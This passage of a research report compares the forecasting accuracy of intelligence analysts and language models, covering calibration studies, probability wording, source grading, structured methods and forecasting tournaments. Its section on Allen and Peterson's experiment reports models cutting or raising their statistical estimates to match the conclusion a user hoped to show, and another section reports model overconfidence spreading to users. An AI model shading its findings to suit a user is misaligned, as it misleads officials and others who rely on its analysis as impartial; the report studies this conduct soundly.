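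The average gap between the probability and the outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market, compared with 0.5 for always saying 50%. The market had more recent information, since administrators posted the questions between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But its lead was largest on the questions posted soonest after the reports and almost disappeared on those posted last, the opposite of what one would expect if fresher news explained the lead.

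Both the reports and the market overestimated how often events would happen. Of the 24 events that the reports rated at around 70%, 8 happened, and of the 22 rated at around 50%, only 2 did. The calibration penalty was 0.097 for the reports and 0.047 for the market. Stastny and Lehner compared these with penalties from earlier studies, including 0.016 for the Canadian forecasts and 0.025 for Tetlock's experts. They had no firm explanation for the difference from the earlier results but thought their questions were particularly hard.

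Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected to how the reports had been scored. The five readers had first given their own forecast on each question, then read the report and stated what it implied. Mandel doubted that anyone could fully set aside a forecast they had just made. He found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the ones they attributed to the reports. Readers who forecast well themselves also made the reports look accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores across the five readers. The five readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so how accurate the reports looked depended heavily on who read them.

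He also worked out Brier scores that Stastny and Lehner had not published:

| Source of the forecast | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|
| readers' own forecasts after reading the report | 0.150 |
| classified prediction market | 0.188 |
| readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.194 |
| reports, as the readers interpreted them | 0.252 |

Five analysts working alone did about as well as the market, so the study gives little evidence that a crowd is better than a single analyst. Mandel concluded that the study neither confirmed nor ruled out an advantage for the market.

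According to Stastny and Lehner's counts, about 18 of the 99 events happened. A forecaster who gave every event an 18% chance would have scored about 0.15, matching the best row in the table and beating the others. Nobody knew that rate in advance, but much of the error seems to have come from expecting dramatic events, and a forecaster could have avoided much of it by remembering that most of the things reports warn about don't happen.

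The reports still seem to have been useful to readers. In 37 cases a reader moved away from the report's conclusion after reading it, and 32 of those moves were in the right direction. Stastny and Lehner suggest that these readers learned from the report's account of what was driving events and drew a better conclusion than its authors had.

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2022), the political scientist Nicholas Miller scored 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons. The judgments came from National Intelligence Estimates, the most formal assessments that US intelligence agencies produce. According to Friedman's summary in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), they were quite overconfident at first and improved over time. An organisation's error rate can therefore differ from one period to another.

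### The claim that superforecasters beat analysts by 30%

The prediction market in Stastny and Lehner's study also figures in the often-repeated claim that amateur "superforecasters" were 30% more accurate than intelligence officers with access to classified information.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA ran a tournament in which five research teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers, and the most accurate 2% became known as superforecasters. Karvetski (2021) reports in *Superforecasters*, a paper from the company that grew out of the project, that superforecasters were over 30% more accurate than US analysts who forecast the same events with classified information.

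The figure first appeared in David Ignatius's column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. He wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. His source was an unnamed participant in the project, and he gave no details of the comparison. Tetlock and Mellers cited the column in their reply to Mandel and Barnes, qualifying the claim with "reportedly".

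The study that people now usually cite came later. Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official in charge of the tournament, and his colleagues compared the project with the classified prediction market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's best method had an average error score of 0.15, 34.7% better than the market's 0.23. These scores are a daily version of the Brier score, so they aren't directly comparable with the other figures in this section. Ignatius can't have relied on the full result, because fewer than 20% of those questions had closed when he wrote.

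Two officers of the company, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, have since explained that the comparison was between the price in the analysts' market and a formula that combined forecasts from ordinary volunteers and superforecasters. It did not compare superforecasters with analysts. They say that the company has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst, and that imprecise wording on its website had added to the confusion.

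Superforecasters and analysts can be compared indirectly. In the following year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, and its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the same formula. If the formula beat the analysts by a third and the superforecasters matched it, perhaps the superforecasters would have beaten the analysts too. That is plausible, but it combines results from two different years and sets of questions.

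Part of the gap probably comes from the formula, which gave more weight to volunteers with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. The analysts' market made no such adjustments. Arb points out that the project's own ordinary prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, though several of the project's other methods came within 2% of it.

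We also don't know how expert the analysts were on these questions. They chose which ones to answer, and a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been casually guessing at the price of the rouble. The volunteers received gift cards worth $150 a year, while the analysts were not paid for taking part.

Volunteers without any secret information, trading in a similar prediction market, did about as well as analysts who had it. When better methods were used to combine the volunteers' forecasts, they did a good deal better than the analysts. Those methods have not been applied to the analysts' own forecasts, so it is unclear how much of the volunteers' advantage came from the methods.

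### Quick answers from 1,894 officials

Friedman has assembled the largest public collection of probability judgments by national security officials. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 students at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, Norway's school for defence intelligence and the Canadian Forces College. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Nearly three quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most groups over 90% of students took part, which limited self-selection.

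Each survey asked the participants to estimate the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements concerned the present, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, for example that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments in all.

The officials were heavily overconfident, especially when they thought something was true:

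| Officials' stated probability | Share of statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 95% | 62% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 10% | 32% |

When participants answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups were overconfident. Some participants answered in the agencies' standard phrases instead of numbers, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Participants' forecasts were, if anything, more overconfident than their answers about the present.

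The mean Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 for always saying 50%. One official in six scored worse than the expected result of random guessing. The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled it out. On the statements they put at 90%, their average Brier score works out at about 0.35, and it would have been about 0.25 had they said 60%. Friedman found that 96% of participants would have improved their scores by being less certain about everything.

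Friedman also tested whether officials lean towards believing the claims they are asked about. Half of a group might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add up to about 100%. Across 280 such questions, the sum averaged 110%, and it exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Friedman connects this to the mistaken belief in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Analysts who estimate how likely one explanation is, without also estimating how likely the alternatives are, may accept it too easily.

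Some participants, chosen at random, first spent about two minutes reading a short account of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their mean score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who hadn't read it, and nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. The officials who read it still did worse than someone who always says 50%. Nobody tested them again later, so we don't know whether the effect lasted.

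Participants answered quickly in a classroom and could not consult colleagues or look anything up. Their answers were not reviewed, and most participants were not analysts. Friedman says the results measure officials' intuitions, not their real work. He argues that the intuitions matter anyway, because first impressions shape later judgment and senior officials often decide in a hurry, without reading a careful report. A bad score on this survey doesn't show that a finished estimate is equally bad.

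### Why careful work and quick answers differ

Canadian analysts who said 90% were usually too cautious, while officials in Friedman's survey who said 90% were wrong 43% of the time. The two groups' work differed in several ways, and it is hard to say how much each one affected their accuracy.

Review and accountability are the most natural explanation. A manager and often several colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts, and the analysts knew sceptical readers would hold them to what they wrote. Mandel and Barnes cite experiments in which people who had to justify their judgments became less overconfident. Friedman suggests that organisations may curb their members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it, producing the underconfidence that Mandel and Barnes found. He adds that group work can also worsen biases, particularly when members already agree.

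But review can't fully explain good calibration. The 41 reports that Stastny and Lehner studied had gone through more review than the Canadian forecasts, with several agencies involved, and were still badly calibrated. The five readers may account for part of that. The rest is probably due to the difficulty of the questions, which were about violence and upheaval that mostly didn't happen.

The choice of questions also affects measured accuracy. Analysts writing a report choose what to forecast and can leave out events on which they have no useful view, whereas Friedman's participants had to answer whatever he asked. Forecasting only foreseeable events may be good practice in a report, but it can make analysts look more accurate than they would be on questions someone else chose.

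None of these researchers scored the same judgments before and after review, so their results don't show how many errors an agency's editing removes. The closest they came was comparing the five readers with the American reports, which had been reviewed. The readers did better, but Mandel disputes the method used in that comparison.

Friedman advises officials who feel 90% sure of a judgment to treat it as closer to 60% likely. That adjustment would have improved most of his participants' scores but worsened those of the Canadian unit, whose forecasts were underconfident. An agency can't tell which way to adjust its forecasts unless it knows whether its own forecasters are overconfident or underconfident.

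### The range of human scores

There is no single human error rate for intelligence work. The Brier scores in these studies run from 0.074 to 0.280:

| Judgments | Source | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| reviewed Canadian forecasts | Mandel and Barnes | 0.074 |
| the same, counting forecasts without numbers as 50% | Mandel and Barnes | 0.097 |
| five US analysts' own forecasts, after and before reading a report | Mandel | 0.150 and 0.194 |
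| US classified prediction market | Mandel | 0.188 |
| US reports, as five readers interpreted them | Mandel | 0.252 |
| officials' quick survey answers | Friedman | 0.280 |

The scores come from different questions, so the order of the rows doesn't rank the people. The bottom row is also mostly judgments about the present, not forecasts. Tetlock's experts are not in the table because the studies here report their calibration and how much variance their forecasts explained, but no comparable Brier score.

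A language model that scored 0.15 on a new set of questions would have half the average error of Friedman's officials and twice that of the Canadian analysts. A seller and an opponent of the model could each cite the ratio that suits them and be arithmetically correct, but both human scores would come from different questions than the model's.

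## How consistent and how biased analysts and models are

If an agency's analysts have a poor average Brier score, the cause may be noise, bias or both. A language model and a group of analysts can have the same total error but a very different mix of noise and bias.

### Different numbers for the same word

Some noise arises even when people agree on the facts, because they attach different numbers to the same phrase. The CIA studied this in the 1960s. According to *Quantifying the qualities of language*, a report that the agency kept classified until 2007 found a surprisingly wide spread in these numbers even within a small group of professional pilots.

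Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, tested analysts' wording separately from their judgment by showing them the chances they had to describe. Twenty-six analysts from a British intelligence organisation looked at 11 grey and black discs, with black covering 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They described in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black, and between them used 145 different phrases. "Likely" stood for chances from 60% to 80%, "unlikely" for 10% to 40% and "possible" for 10% to 60%. None of the 26 used "roughly even chance", the phrase that Directive 203 prescribes for the middle of the scale. Dhami also describes a similar test by Wallsten and colleagues, in which 119 CIA analysts used 170 phrases. Each of those analysts was fairly consistent, so most of the variation was between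 people.

In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) worked in the other direction, from words to numbers. They asked 34 Canadian and 27 British analysts to rate how well each of 11 probabilities fitted a given phrase. The table shows the average of the best-fitting numbers, with the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread) in brackets, and the official ranges of the US agencies and Britain's Defence Intelligence at the time.

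| Phrase | US range | British range | Canadian analysts | British analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remote chance | 1–5% | under 10% | 23% (31) | 17% (32) |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 15–20% | 31% (29) | 28% (28) |
| likely | 55–80% | 55–70% | 69% (25) | 74% (20) |
| very likely | 80–95% | 75–85% | 83% (17) | 83% (11) |
| almost certainly | 95–99% | over 90% | 84% (24) | 89% (15) |

The official American and British scales differ on every phrase, even though the two countries routinely share intelligence. The British analysts' readings fell inside the American ranges 53% of the time and inside the British ones 56% of the time. For "remote chance", the standard deviation is larger than the average, so some analysts must have given very high numbers, perhaps because they misread the phrase. In samples this small, a few such answers widen the spread a lot.

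Ho and colleagues then built a new scale from the Canadians' answers, and the British analysts' readings fell inside its ranges 79% of the time. Part of the gain over the American scale comes from wider ranges at the two ends, where the American ranges are very narrow.

Individual analysts are also inconsistent in their own judgments. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, asked 41 analysts for a best estimate, a lower limit and an upper limit for "likely" and "unlikely", with other tasks in between. About a quarter gave numbers that were inconsistent with each other. The analysts also mixed up probability and confidence, which Directive 203 requires them to keep apart. A phrase such as "high confidence" should narrow the range around an estimate, but it mostly changed the estimate itself.

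Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, found that members of the public interpreted the American probability phrases much more uniformly when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words. It was hard to get readers to use the same ranges when the ranges were in a separate table or a pop-up note. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment on a NATO scale in which 1,202 online participants agreed better with the official meaning when they saw ranges, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

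The official probability phrases also lose information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts by 1,832 Good Judgment Project volunteers to the categories behind those phrases. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

A language model could be set up to use the same phrase for the same probability range every time, which would remove the variation among writers. But readers would still interpret "likely" differently, some as 60% and others as 85%, so much of this noise would remain whether an analyst or a model drafts the assessment. Stating the probability as a number is a simpler fix than replacing the analyst.

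### Ratings for sources

Before analysts judge anything, someone has usually graded the incoming reports. In a system the US Army and NATO have long used, a letter from A ("completely reliable") to E ("unreliable") describes the source, and a number from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable") describes the information. F and 6 mean the rater can't judge. A probably true report from a fairly reliable source gets C2.

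Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked 37 US Army captains finishing an intelligence course to imagine a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day. They saw the source's rating and estimated the probability of an attack. Their estimates ranged from 40% to 80% for a "fairly reliable" source (grade C) and from 15% to 70% for a "not usually reliable" one (grade D). At least one officer therefore trusted a grade D source more than another trusted a grade C source. Samet had excluded 12 other officers for incoherent answers, so the spread among all participants was probably wider.

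The officers did agree on which reports were better, though not on how good each one was. When they put numbers on all 25 combinations of letter and number, the average correlation between any two officers' rankings was 0.89. Disagreement about how good a report is does less harm when an analyst is choosing which of two reports to believe than when the analyst has to decide whether a single report justifies a warning.

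The Army's field manual also required raters to judge the source and the information independently. Only 10 of the 37 officers treated the two ratings as unrelated, and the rest expected a good source to come with a good report. Samet describes an earlier Army field exercise in which raters had behaved the same way: 87% of the rated reports had matching grades (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and B2 alone made up 74%. A follow-up study compared the ratings of officers on an intelligence course with their school's official answers. The officers differed from the school about 15% of the time on the source and 49% on the information, and a step-by-step decision chart did not help.

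A model could convert each grade to the same probability every time, which would remove the spread that Samet found among readers. But it couldn't recover distinctions that the raters never recorded. If three quarters of incoming reports carry the grade B2, neither a model nor an analyst can learn much from it.

### The same evidence, different conclusions

Experts who agree on the meaning of every word can still draw different conclusions from the same material. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data set and question. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89, meaning the factor under study slightly lowered the odds of the outcome, to 2.93, meaning it nearly tripled them. The differences came from reasonable choices about what to include and how to model it, and the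 teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain them. The true answer was unknown, so the experiment measured disagreement rather than error.

Those were academic researchers with numerical data and plenty of time. The nearest equivalent among analysts is the group of five who read the same American intelligence reports and made forecasts of very different quality.

A model can be much more consistent than this. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, put thousands of yes-or-no reasoning questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and repeated them five times. Fewer than 2% of the answers changed in each repetition. But a yes-or-no answer leaves little room to vary. A page of analysis can vary in many more ways, and Air Force staff had that kind of work in mind when they warned that identical inputs can produce different outputs.

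### Bias, and the method meant to cure it

Three biases worry people who train analysts. Confirmation bias is the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for a view one already holds. Framing effects occur when people change their answer because the same facts are worded differently. Order effects, also called serial position effects, occur when people give extra weight to what they read first or last.

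The framing effect is easy to produce in ordinary people. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 participants make classic choices through a chatbot. In one, the chatbot gave some participants the distance to a restaurant in miles and others the distance in minutes. Participants showed a framing effect and preferred whichever option the chatbot presented as the existing arrangement. Some of these effects grew when participants first had a mentally demanding conversation, which is a bad sign for analysts who work under time pressure.

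Pilli and Nallur then asked language models to predict what each participant had chosen. The models reproduced the human pattern of bias, and the GPT-4 family matched it more closely than GPT-5 or the open models did. Because the models were predicting people's choices rather than making their own, this doesn't show that GPT-5's judgments are less biased.

Intelligence agencies have tried to train these biases away with structured methods. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. The analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, and keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it. Having to look for evidence against every hypothesis is meant to stop analysts from simply collecting support for a favourite.

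Controlled tests have been disappointing:

- Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem for which the researchers could calculate the right probabilities. The analysts trained in ACH skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.
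- Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just learned ACH with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate.
- Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of ACH that the British Cabinet Office taught to analysts. It had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on order effects.

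These were small experiments with recently trained people, so they could have missed a modest benefit, and an analyst with years of practice might use the table better. But an agency can't treat ACH as evidence that its analysts are free of bias. The method may even add noise, because two analysts can mark the same item differently in every row.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts. This worked better than the table, reducing the average error by 61%.

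### Pushing a model towards an answer

Models have no career to protect and no theory of their own to defend, so one might expect them to resist the pressures that bend human analysis. Allen and Peterson tested this on 14 models from four companies:

| Company | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini, o3, o4-mini |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet |
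| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash |
| xAI | Grok-4 and Grok-4 Fast |

The researchers generated five years of prices for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which had merged, so they knew the mergers' true effect. Prices eventually rose by 7–10% in three departments and were unaffected in the other three, an average increase of about 4%. The rise came gradually and at different times in different hospitals, so a crude comparison would miss it or get its size wrong. Each model could run its own statistical code.

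Allen and Peterson gave each model the same data and question with three versions of the instructions. The neutral version asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after merging. In the second, the user wanted "to show" that they did, and in the third, that they did not. Allen and Peterson ran each version 30 times per model (15 for Google's, which cost more), then repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 answers in all.

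They scored accuracy on the neutral version and then measured how far the estimate fell when the user hoped for no effect, as a share of where it had started:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\text{neutral estimate} - \text{estimate under pressure}}{\text{neutral estimate}}$$

A model that estimated a 4% rise when asked neutrally and a 1% rise when asked to show no rise would have a shift of 0.75. A model that ignored the user's wishes would have a shift of zero.

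The models that came closest to the truth on the neutral version were often the ones whose estimates shifted most with what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted no effect. The better models also generally raised their estimates when asked to show a rise. Across the 14 models, newer releases tended to be more accurate and easier to sway. The same patterns appeared in the shop data.

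Allen and Peterson suggest that one ability may explain both results. A model that can see several defensible ways to analyse the data has more ways to reach the answer a user wants, and a model that is good at inferring what people mean will notice the user's hint. Training may add to this, since developers reward models for answers that human raters like. This explanation fits the results, but their experiment didn't test it.

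One objection is that "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" is close to an order, and a junior researcher who received it might also look for an analysis that gave the desired result. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could change the presentation or add caveats, but should not change the estimate. That is a fair standard for an analyst, whom Directive 203 requires to be independent of political considerations. No people took the test, though, so it can't show that models change their estimates to suit a request more readily than analysts do.

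Consistent answers are also no help if they are wrong. A model that reports an absurd 15% rise whatever the user wants gets a perfect score for resisting pressure. An agency would do better with a model that answers neutral questions accurately, even if leading questions sway it, provided the agency can make sure that its staff ask neutral questions, but an official who already believes that a factory makes nerve agent is unlikely to ask one.

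The companies have since replaced the leading models on this list. The trend across the 14 models gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve, but so few models are weak evidence about the next ones. The task was also statistical, with a definite answer, and Allen and Peterson don't claim that the same trade-off appears in looser kinds of judgment. Their test varied the user's stated goal but not the order of the evidence, so it doesn't measure order effects.

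### Models that are too sure

Sun and colleagues tested whether models' stated confidence reflects how likely they are to be wrong. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 computer-generated questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. Each model answered yes or no and stated its confidence. People recruited online answered a sample of the same questions in the same way.

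People answered 66% of the questions correctly and thought they had answered 70% correctly. They were about as accurate as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and slightly less accurate than o1. All five models overestimated their accuracy by far more, from about 20 percentage points for o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. The models expressed similar confidence although their accuracy differed widely, so the better models were less overconfident mainly because they were right more often.

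People and models were about equally overconfident when they claimed to be certain. People who said 100% were right 81% of the time, and the three best models were right about 80–86% of the time. People who said 50% were no longer overconfident, since they were right 54% of the time. But GPT-4o and o1 became more overconfident as their stated confidence fell. Their accuracy dropped about 25 points for each 10-point drop in confidence, which implies that they were right only 55–60% of the time when they said 90%. National security officials in Friedman's survey did about as badly when they said 90%, although they were answering different questions.

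These models date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the exact gaps are not a reliable guide to current models. Sun and colleagues doubt that size and knowledge alone will solve the problem, because accuracy fell more steeply for the more advanced models in their test. They also report, from separate work, that framing effects are weaker in larger and newer models, but that the improvement seems to be levelling off. This seems to conflict with Allen and Peterson's finding that newer models are easier to sway. Both results may be right, since rewording a choice is different from telling a model which conclusion the user wants.

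An overconfident model can also make its user more overconfident. In a second experiment, people answered a question, saw the answer of one of the three best models and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 when they also saw its stated confidence. Nearly all of the change came from people who had been unsure.

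### Trading noise for bias

If an agency replaces many analysts with one model, it removes the noise that comes from differences between analysts but takes on whatever bias the model has. Whether this makes its judgments more accurate depends on how large the noise and the bias are, and on how many analysts it would otherwise have consulted.

Suppose analysts are estimating how many missile launchers a country has. On average they are 5 too high, and their individual estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 20. A model gives the same answer every time, and it is 15 too high. Averaging $n$ independent estimates divides the variance part of the mean squared error by $n$:

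$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

| Source of the estimate | Squared bias | Variance left | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one analyst | 25 | 400 | 425 | 21 launchers |
| average of five analysts | 25 | 80 | 105 | 10 launchers |
| the model, asked once | 225 | 0 | 225 | 15 launchers |
| the model, asked twenty times | 225 | 0 | 225 | 15 launchers |

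The model's estimates are more accurate than a single analyst's but less accurate than the average of five analysts' estimates. Averaging repeated estimates from the model doesn't help, because they don't vary. The analysts' advantage shrinks if they share sources and assumptions, since averaging only reduces independent errors.

This favors a model most in offices where one person writes the assessment and nobody checks it against a second opinion, and less where several people judge the same question separately and their numbers are combined. Few agencies seem to combine judgments this way, although doing so is cheap and did more for accuracy than ACH in the 2018 experiment. A model's estimate can also be included in the average. In Sun and colleagues' data, people and models were unsure about different questions (the correlation between their confidence levels was only 0.08), so each may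 help where the other is weak.

A model that follows its user's wishes, as in Allen and Peterson's results, isn't free of noise. If one official asks it to show that a government will fall and another asks it to show the opposite, they may get different answers from the same reports. The two errors might cancel out across the agency, but each official sees only one answer, which seems to come from an impartial source and matches what they already thought. A single analyst who briefed both officials would at least have to give them the same assessment or notice the difference.

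As a remedy, Allen and Peterson propose asking every question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms and distrusting any conclusion that changes with the wording. This is easier with a model than with a person because a model can answer each version in a fresh session. An analyst remembers the first answer, so Friedman had to give opposite versions of his questions to different halves of a group.

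An agency can also measure a steady bias and correct for it, which it can't do with noise. It can test a model on a thousand questions with known answers in an afternoon, while no group of analysts would answer that many. But the correction has to match the error at each level of confidence. Subtracting 15 points from every answer would have roughly corrected GPT-4o's confidence when it claimed to be certain, but left it much too confident when it said 90%.

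## Language models scored against human forecasters

Forecasting tournaments can put the same questions to people and models before anyone knows the answers, so their scores can be compared. By late 2026 the best AI systems in these tournaments forecast about as well as teams of top human forecasters. The human forecasters were volunteers and professionals with strong records, not intelligence analysts.

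### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus is an online platform where people post probabilities for future events. Since 2024 it has also run tournaments for bots, programs that send a question to one or more language models, usually with recent news, and submit the answer. It compares the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly.

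Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describe a tournament held between January and April 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Professional forecasters answered 99 of these, which Metaculus picked at random. They had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see what the professionals had said. Metaculus chose the ten bots to compare with the professionals by their scores on the other questions, so a bot couldn't qualify through luck on the 99.

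For a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities. Metaculus then calculated

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}\right),$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Suppose the professionals put an event at 80% and the bots put it at 60%. If it happens, the bots score $100 \times \ln(0.6/0.8) = -29$. If it doesn't, they score $100 \times \ln(0.4/0.2) = +69$. Confident mistakes are very expensive: a bot team that gives 1% to an event that happens, when the professionals gave it 20%, scores about −300.

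*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) added a sixth season to the series. The middle column below, calculated by reversing the formula, shows how much less probability the bots gave, on average (geometric mean), to what happened.

| Season | Bot team's score | Probability given to the actual outcome, compared with the professionals | Professionals ahead by more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
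| third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less | yes |
| fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less | no |
| first quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less | yes |
| second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% less | yes |
| spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% less | no |
| summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less | no |

Luck can't plausibly explain the improvement since 2025, because the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The interval ran from −28.63 to −11.41 in the second quarter of 2025 and from −4.87 to 2.37 in spring 2026. But the 2026 interval includes zero, so the scores don't show which team is better. If results varied as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need roughly 830 questions instead of 99 to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from zero.

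The professionals won 64% of the spring questions, according to Metaculus, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, which brought the average margin close to zero. The bots did better than the professionals on numeric questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. These subgroups are small, but the yes-or-no questions are closer to intelligence forecasts, which are more often about whether something will happen than about a quantity.

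The best individual forecasters were still people. In spring, nine of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. In summer, only four did, and bots took four of the top ten places. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because luck has more influence on a ranking of many individuals.

These results are also weak evidence of how accurate a language model is when someone simply asks it for a probability. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search for news, give a model a prompt of about 30 lines and combine five of its answers. The best of these finished second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. The bots ahead of it mostly use more elaborate systems, with repeated searches and several models. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten, so an agency could probably afford to build such a system, but an analyst who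 types a question into a chat window shouldn't expect the same accuracy.

### The Metaculus Cup

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete on one leaderboard. The spring 2026 Cup had about fifty questions, such as who would win Nepal's elections. People came first and second, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reported that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot led and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

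De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such tournaments closer to exhibition matches than to head-to-head tests. Luck matters a lot over fifty questions, and when there are many entrants, the winner is the luckiest of the good ones. Still, the Cup shows that bots can now compete with strong human forecasters, which de Neufville had doubted a year earlier.

The same result can look excellent or mediocre depending on the human baseline. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd in the spring Cup, which put it in the top 3% of 1,130 people, according to Metaculus's *AI forecasting in 2026*. Most of those people had answered too few questions to compete. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot was also 33rd, which is below the middle.

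### ForecastBench and the finding of parity

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from public statistics such as share prices, economic indicators and counts of violent events. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket and Metaculus, and cover events such as elections. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

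*A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that leading models at the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the median of ordinary people with little or no forecasting experience, and significantly worse than the superforecasters' median. By October 2025 the public's median had fallen to 22nd place. The best model's Brier score was 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Extending the trend in a straight line, the Institute estimated that models would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

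AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, they did so on dataset questions in May 2026, and by July several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the Institute considers the better test of human-like skill because they often call for judgment about one-off events.

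The Institute tested how often chance would produce the remaining gap between each system and the superforecasters if the two were equally accurate. It would do so 41% of the time for Cassi and 14–16% of the time for the systems from Google DeepMind and xAI. The test therefore doesn't establish a difference in accuracy, but it doesn't show that they are equal either. The Institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority and may shift as more questions resolve.

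Early rankings on ForecastBench have shifted before. Its preliminary leaderboard scores new systems only on dataset questions, after as few as 225 have resolved. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on this leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by mid-April. In July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. That lead is much broader, but it still covers only dataset questions, the kind that suits computers best.

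### A human baseline from 2024

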